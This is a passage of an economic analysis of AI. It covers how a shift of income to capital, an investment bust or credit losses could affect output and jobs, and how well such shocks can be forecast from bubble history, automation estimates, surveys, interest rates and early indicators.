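Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model a whole economy in which workers spend all their income and owners save part of theirs. In the model, AI raises the capital share from 40 to 43 percent and lets the economy produce 10 percent more once firms have built enough equipment. The table shows where the economy ends up under two policies, starting from an output of 100.

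| | Before AI | Central bank keeps its real interest rate unchanged | Central bank maintains full employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 53 | 62.7 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 40 | 47.3 |

Because workers spend everything they earn, owners as a group can earn only as much as they themselves spend and invest. If the real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation) doesn't change, that amount stays at 40. If 40 is now 43 percent of output, output must be 93. A shift of 3 percentage points in the division of income therefore reduces output by 7 percent, although the economy could have produced 10 percent more.

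If the central bank cuts interest rates enough, owners spend and invest more, and the slump becomes a boom. Workers still lose at first, because their share of income falls before the new equipment is in place. Fornaro and Wolf stress that they are not predicting a slump. Their result contradicts the essay, in which lower rates cannot repair the damage because cheap AI caused it.

### When the replies fail

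Critics of the essay say that income does not vanish when it moves to owners, who will invest or spend it. The essay describes a company that cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI budget from $5 million to $20 million. If the workers who lost $30 million used to spend 90 percent of it, their spending falls by $27 million. The AI suppliers receive $15 million more, and if half of that goes to imported equipment, $7.5 million stays in the country. The company's owners keep the other $15 million and, at the 40 percent rate assumed earlier, spend $6 million. The $7.5 million and the $6 million replace only half of the lost spending. The critics' argument is stronger if the laid-off workers find other jobs or suppliers buy more at home, and weaker if investment stops.

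Flight also expects lower prices to make everyone's money go further. That requires companies to pass on their savings instead of keeping them as profit, and customers to want to buy more. He notes that in 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour working week and underestimated how much people would want. But Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, points out that rich owners may already have enough of most things. Lower prices also don't reduce debts, so a borrower with a $500,000 mortgage still owes the same amount when their pay falls.

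Central banks face two problems in Fornaro and Wolf's model. Early on, keeping everyone employed requires lower real wages, because firms need fewer workers for the same output. Employers rarely cut pay, so the central bank has to let higher prices reduce real wages instead. That would be awkward in late 2026, when expensive oil is already raising prices. Later, workers' weak spending lowers the interest rate needed for full employment, possibly below zero. If the central bank cannot cut rates that far, borrowing stays too expensive. If prices also fall by 2 percent a year, a loan at zero interest has a real cost of 2 percent.

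Governments could step in at that point. Fornaro and Wolf favour employment subsidies or lower taxes on pay, which make workers cheaper to employ and leave them with more to spend. The essay's objection is that most of Washington's revenue comes from people's pay, so it would fall just as more people needed help. The United States could borrow the difference, but many governments have less room to borrow than they used to. The BIS calculates that rich countries' deficits before interest payments, adjusted for the state of the economy, have averaged 1.9 percent of GDP since 2022, up from 1.1 percent over the previous two decades. Acting quickly is a bigger problem than finding the money. The tax cut of 2001 came quickly because the president had proposed it before the recession began.

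### Loans that fail because AI succeeds

The essay's financial crisis starts with software companies that investment funds bought using borrowed money. Lenders expected customers to renew their subscriptions every year. When AI makes the software easy to replace, the companies lose that revenue and default on their loans. The largest default in the story is on a $5 billion loan to Zendesk, which makes customer-service software. Life insurers hold many such loans, in some cases because the firms that make the loans also own the insurers.

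According to the BIS, private credit funds that lend directly to companies have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology firms in five years, to about 15 percent of their portfolios, and several funds often lend to the same software company. This exposure is large, but it does not necessarily mean large losses, because many software companies could survive by cutting costs.

Mortgages are the weakest part of the scenario. In the essay, AI has damaged the incomes that borrowers need to repay $13 trillion of American mortgages, but even in its imagined June 2028, late payments are well below their 2008 level.

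### A bust and job losses at the same time

The essay contains no investment bust. Chip makers report record revenue throughout, and the hyperscalers spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres. Yet in the same essay, an AI agent can do the work of the $180,000 product manager for $200 a month. At that price, AI companies would need 250 million such agents, more than there are workers in the United States, to earn $600 billion a year, the low end of the hyperscalers' spending.

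If AI became that good and that cheap, office workers would lose their jobs and data-centre owners would lose money. In this profitability bust, private credit funds could lose on both kinds of loan, because their software loans fail when AI is good and their data-centre loans fail when it earns too little. If they then lent less to everyone else, the result could be a recession, and American employers have tended to cut routine jobs in recessions. Flight relies on the owners' investment to support demand, but that investment would be shrinking too. In the severe case worked out earlier, the end of the data-centre boom cost 2.3 percent of GDP in a year, not counting any job losses to AI.

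A bust could instead slow the job losses. If AI companies are selling their services below cost and investors are covering the difference, prices will rise when the investors leave, and some companies will find clerks cheaper than AI. But if prices have fallen because computing has become cheaper, they will stay low after the investors leave.

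## How well can such transitions be forecast?

Governments, employers and workers could prepare for an AI bust or for rapid job losses if they knew which was coming and when. Economists have tried to forecast both, and they have more evidence on busts because share price records cover a century of booms.

### Forty surges in share prices

The economist Eugene Fama doubts that anyone can identify a bubble before it bursts. He argues that, on average, shares do not perform unusually badly after a steep rise. Greenwood, Shleifer and You tested this in *Bubbles for Fama* (2017), using American share prices from 1926 to 2014. They sorted companies into 48 industries and found 40 cases in which an industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. They counted a crash if the shares then fell by at least 40 percent from a high point within the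 next two years.

Twenty-one of the 40 surges ended in a crash. The table shows how often crashes followed rises of different sizes, in the United States and in other countries.

| Rise over two years, in total and relative to the market | Crashed, US industries | Crashed, other countries |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |
| Any two-year period, for comparison | 14% | 24% |

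The 80 percent figure comes from only 15 cases, and the cases overlap. Four of the 40 surges, for example, were parts of the dot-com boom. But the pattern in other countries is similar.

Fama was still right about the average. In the two years after a surge, the industries that crashed lost 42 percent and the other 19 gained 46 percent, for an average return of about zero. An investor who sold after every surge would have avoided the crashes but missed the gains.

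The timing of a crash was no easier to forecast. Even in the industries that crashed, shares peaked on average six months after the surge qualified for the list, at a price 30 percent higher. Someone who borrowed shares and sold them for 100 when the surge qualified, hoping to buy them back for less, would have been down 30 at the peak.

Other information helped to separate the surges that crashed from those that didn't. Before a crash, share prices tended to become more volatile and rise faster and faster, companies sold more new shares, and young companies outperformed old ones. Heavy trading was common in both groups, so it didn't help to predict crashes. Some of these patterns could be coincidences because there were so few cases, but volatility and share sales also helped to predict crashes abroad.

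The delay between a peak in share prices and a fall in investment has varied. British railway spending peaked two years after railway shares did, while American telecom companies cut their spending within a year of the Nasdaq's peak. A forecast of a share crash may therefore give some warning of a fall in construction, but not of when it will happen.

### Could a bubble be visible only afterwards?

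Pástor and Veronesi (2009) argue in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* that share prices can rise and collapse during a technological revolution even if investors make no mistakes. At first, only a few small companies use the new technology. If it fails, their shareholders lose money but the rest of the economy is barely affected, so investors don't demand much extra return for the risk. As the technology proves itself, the whole economy becomes likely to adopt it. Everyone's wealth then depends on how well it works, so investors demand a higher return, which can push prices down.

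Suppose investors expect a company to be worth 200 in ten years and require a return of 5 percent a year. They will pay 123 for it today. After good news, they expect it to be worth 220, but they also conclude that the whole economy will depend on the technology, so they now require 8 percent. The price falls by 17 percent, to 102.

Nobody in this model expects the fall, because nobody knows beforehand which technologies will spread through the whole economy. Historians study technologies they already know succeeded, whereas investors in 1995 had to price the internet alongside inventions that failed.

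Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with its original code and found that the price collapse depends on the simplifying assumption that the economy decides whether to adopt the technology only once, on a fixed date. Shortly before that date, a little good news can switch the decision from never adopting to adopting right away, and the risk jumps. If firms can adopt at any time, the risk builds up gradually and share prices keep rising.

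Pástor and Veronesi reported similar results for the flexible version, but there they showed share prices relative to the companies' book value, a ratio that can fall while prices rise. *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025), an Advisor Perspectives column, uses their work to predict lower valuations for AI shares as AI's importance becomes clearer. Those valuations can also fall without a crash if profits grow faster than prices.

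The theory also requires prices to fall while profits are still improving. In the dot-com crash, profitability fell along with prices. Between October 2022 and December 2025, the profitability and share prices of AI companies rose together. Gutierrez and Ready's objection seems convincing, but the warning about hindsight doesn't depend on the theory. A list of past booms that includes only famous crashes makes the next crash look more certain than it is. Greenwood and colleagues avoided this by including price surges that did not end in a crash.

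### The 47 percent of jobs at risk

The most famous forecast of automation, Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation. Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine-learning researchers, "subjectively hand-labelled" 70 occupations as 1 if computers could do the work and 0 if not (quoted in emptywheel's *The Future of Work Part 4*, 2017). A statistical program then used these labels and the skills each occupation required to estimate a probability of computerisation for all 702 occupations in the study. Those above 70 percent counted as high risk.

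The high-risk group included most service and sales jobs, from fast-food counter attendants to medical transcriptionists, according to a London School of Economics blog post (LSE, 2013).

Critics objected that people with the same job title do different work. In a 2016 study for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used survey data on individual workers' tasks and estimated that 9 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. A later OECD study estimated the share at 14 percent across its member countries.

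The choice of method can completely change a forecast of job losses. Suppose computers can do 60 percent of the work of each of 100 bookkeepers. A researcher who classes the whole occupation as automatable counts 100 jobs at risk. One who counts only workers with more than 70 percent of their tasks automatable finds none. If employers reorganise the work and customers want no more bookkeeping than before, 60 jobs disappear.

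Frey and Osborne estimated what computers could do, perhaps within a decade or two, not how many people would lose their jobs. Many readers took their estimate as a forecast of mass unemployment, which did not happen. American employers had about 136 million people on their payrolls in late 2013 and more than 155 million in 2025, while the unemployment rate fell from about 7 percent to a little over 4 percent.

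The estimate's timetable runs as late as 2033, so it could still look better by then. But its ranking of occupations has held up poorly. It gave software developers and writers only about a 4 percent probability of being automated. Korinek and colleagues now assume almost the opposite, that AI will not affect manual jobs until 2030.

### Productivity worked out from spending plans

Wachter and Wachter calculate how productive AI must be to justify what the five largest data-centre builders are spending, rather than asking what AI can do. They assume that the companies expect at least to break even.

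The companies spent $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. If their equipment lasts four years and that spending only replaced what had worn out, they owned about $620 billion of equipment. Their spending from 2024 to 2027 should total $2,452 billion. The table divides up that total, assuming for simplicity that all the expansion happens in the first year.

| What the money pays for, 2024–27 | Billion dollars |
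|---|---|
| Replacing old equipment in the first year | 155 |
| Expanding the stock from 620 to 1,667 | 1,047 |
| Replacing a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years | 1,250 |
| Total | 2,452 |

The stock of equipment grows by a factor of about 2.7. In the model, companies want equipment in proportion to its productivity, so productivity in the AI sector must have risen by the same factor.

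Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030. Before the boom, the AI sector produced about 3.1 percent of GDP. The third column multiplies this share by 2.7 for each jump, and the last column gives their own results.

| Total jumps by 2030 | Chance | AI output, with pre-boom GDP at 100 | Added GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | 8.3 | 5% |
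| Two | 50% | 22.4 | 20% |
| Three | 25% | 60.3 | 58% |

The range is so wide because each jump multiplies an already larger sector. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 percent chance because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, not because they estimated it. With a 20 percent chance each year, the average gain across the three outcomes would fall from about 26 percent of GDP to about 12 percent.

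Their method also can't detect a bust, because it assumes that the companies are not wasting their money. Telecom companies increased their annual spending 2.6-fold between 1995 and 2000. By the same reasoning, this would have been evidence of a large and lasting gain in productivity, but by 2002 spending had fallen almost to its 1995 level.

Overinvestment in a race between rivals would also distort the result. If the companies have spent 1.5 times as much as makes sense, the formula implies a jump of 1.9 times and a GDP gain of about 3 percent. If they have spent three times as much as makes sense, the jump is 1.2 times and the gain is about half a percent. Applying the formula to each company separately gives a jump of 2.0 times for Amazon and 6.1 times for Oracle. Oracle has the weakest finances of the five, so its figure may reflect the size of its gamble more than the effect of AI.

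Wachter and Wachter acknowledge these problems but think the estimate could also be too low, because cautious managers may be spending less than AI justifies and dominant companies may hold back capacity to keep prices high. They note that the boom so far appears in investment data but not in productivity data.

### What the public and the experts expect

In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults through the polling company Morning Consult. They asked when AI would match skilled professionals at eight tasks, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

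Of the respondents, 52 percent expected AI to be able to run a small online business without employees by 2030. Views on harder tasks were more divided. A Nobel-level scientific discovery by AI was expected by then by 39 percent, while 40 percent said AI would never make one. The median respondent expected AI to handle six of the eight tasks, but expected people to use it for only 40 percent of the work it could do. Respondents expected displaced workers to need about eight months to find a new job, compared with three in normal times.

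Korinek and colleagues put each person's answers into their model. The table shows the results for the 3,259 people who answered every question.

| Result for 2030 | Median | Middle half of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +8.6% | +3% to +19% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 5.3% | 3% to 10% |
| Labour share | 57.2% | 55% to 59% |
| Unemployment rate | 4.6% | 4% to 6% |

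These results are close to the substantial scenario partly because Korinek and colleagues took the inputs they had not asked about, such as the number of new tasks and the supply of capital, from that scenario. Respondents did not forecast GDP or unemployment themselves, and the 30 percent who answered every question may differ from the rest.

Economists' estimates are generally lower. Aldasoro and colleagues find that the median estimate of AI's contribution to productivity growth is about 0.5 percentage points a year, or roughly 3.5 percent over seven years. Acemoglu's estimate is far lower.

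Economic forecasts that depend on when AI will match or surpass people are at least as unstable as forecasts of that date, which have changed quickly. Wachter and Wachter report that forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their median date for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, from about 2060 to 2028 within four years. In a survey, 2,778 AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the same survey a year before.

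### What interest rates can reveal

Investors with money at stake might forecast better than survey respondents. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and companies that expect high returns want to borrow more. Both should push up long-term, inflation-adjusted interest rates. If these rates stay low, investors may not expect an AI boom.

Wachter and Wachter's calculations suggest that this signal is weak. If investors are moderately averse to risk, the interest rate on a perfectly safe loan is 3.6 percent without AI and 4.2 percent after three jumps, although GDP is then 58 percent higher. The difference is small because investors who expect to be richer but aren't sure of it still want safe assets, and their demand holds the rate down.

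Government bonds are also not perfectly safe. If AI raised growth by 2 percentage points for 30 years and deficits before interest did not change, American government debt would fall from about 120 percent of GDP to about 65 percent. Lenders would worry less about repayment, which could lower the government's borrowing costs by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points and hide much of the rise in interest rates from expected growth.

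A shift of income from workers to owners would pull interest rates down further, since owners save more. Government borrowing or expensive oil can raise rates for reasons unrelated to AI. Flat rates therefore cannot rule out either a boom or a loss of income for workers. A sudden fall in both rates and AI shares would be more informative, because it would suggest that investors expect a slump and central bank rate cuts.

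Share prices allow a similar calculation. In May 2026, dividends on large American companies were 1.06 percent of their share prices. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors want a return of about 8 percent a year after inflation, including 5 percentage points to compensate for risk. To justify those prices, dividends must then grow by about 7 percent a year, which would require roughly a 4 percent chance of another AI jump every year after 2030. But if investors accept 3 points for risk, growth of less than 5 percent is enough. Companies also return money by buying back their own shares, which further lowers the required growth.

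### Why the forecasts go wrong

Automation can arrive abruptly even when the technology improves steadily, because a firm switches only once the machine is cheaper than the worker. Suppose a person does a task for $100, while AI costs $400 this year and its cost halves every year. After two years AI costs $100, and hardly anyone uses it. A year later it costs $50, and every firm has a reason to switch. A forecaster who extrapolated from adoption in the earlier years would have predicted almost no switching. In a real economy, AI becomes cheaper than people at different times for different tasks, which makes the change more gradual.

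Nobody knows how quickly firms will adopt AI after that point. Korinek and colleagues assume that its use follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first and then faster. The table shows the share of all work done with AI, calculated from their curves.

| Date | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Mid-2027 | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| Mid-2028 | 2.6% | 5.3% | 11.6% |
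| Start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

In mid-2027, the modest and substantial scenarios differ by less than one percent of work, which is too little for current measurements to detect reliably. In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI. These firms employed 32 percent of workers, because large firms were more likely to use it. Neither figure measures how much of their work firms did with AI, so Korinek and colleagues had to choose a starting value.

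People also react to forecasts. The hundred-day claim about internet traffic encouraged companies to lay more fibre, and Citrini Research's essay may have moved share prices in a day. If lenders believe a forecast of a bust, they may stop lending to data-centre contractors and cause one. A warning about job losses could instead end up looking mistaken, if a government responds by paying for retraining in time and fewer people lose their income.

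In September 2026, Pablo Hernández de Cos, the head of the BIS, said AI makes economies harder for central banks to interpret because it affects demand, supply and financial markets at the same time (Reuters, *AI boom poses new financial stability risks, BIS head says*, 2026). For example, output growth of 4 percent looks the same at first whether or not the economy's capacity has grown as much. If AI has raised capacity by 4 percent, the growth can continue. If capacity has grown by only 2 percent and the rest of the growth comes from data-centre orders and rising share prices, consumer prices will start to rise, and output will drop when the orders stop.

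### Early signs of each shock

Unemployment would rise in either shock, so it can't tell them apart. The indicators in the table should move differently.

| Indicator | AI bust | Income moving to capital |
|---|---|---|
| Builders' orders and new leases | Fall | Keep rising |
| Cost of renting AI computers | Falls as capacity stands idle | Stays high while capacity is scarce |
| AI companies' finances | Less cash, costlier loans | Higher profits |
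| First job losses | Construction, equipment and finance | Office work |
| Pay in office jobs | Moves with other pay | Falls behind other pay |
| Share of work done with AI | Levels off | Rises quickly |

A slowdown in spending commitments should be the earliest warning of a bust, because companies sign contracts before they spend. Microsoft's promised payments on leases that had not yet started rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. If such totals stop growing, construction will probably slow later, as it did in Britain after Parliament authorised fewer railways. A fall in AI companies' spare cash is a weaker sign, because it also happens in booms that later pay off.

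The early evidence on jobs is weak but points towards some displacement. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, between late 2023 and late 2025 employment grew about 0.8 percentage points less in the American industries most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. Unemployment rose by 0.75 points between 2023 and 2025 in the countries best prepared for AI and stayed flat in the others, though these groups also differ in income and policy. In recent calls with investors, nearly 80 percent of firms said they planned to automate more of their work. Managers have reasons to sound ambitious on such calls, so hiring and pay are better evidence. Both are also better early signs than the labour share, which statisticians publish quarterly and often revise.

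Falling rents for computing are hard to interpret, because rents also fall when better chips arrive. If rents fell while AI use kept rising and office pay fell behind, the investment and wage shocks could be arriving together.
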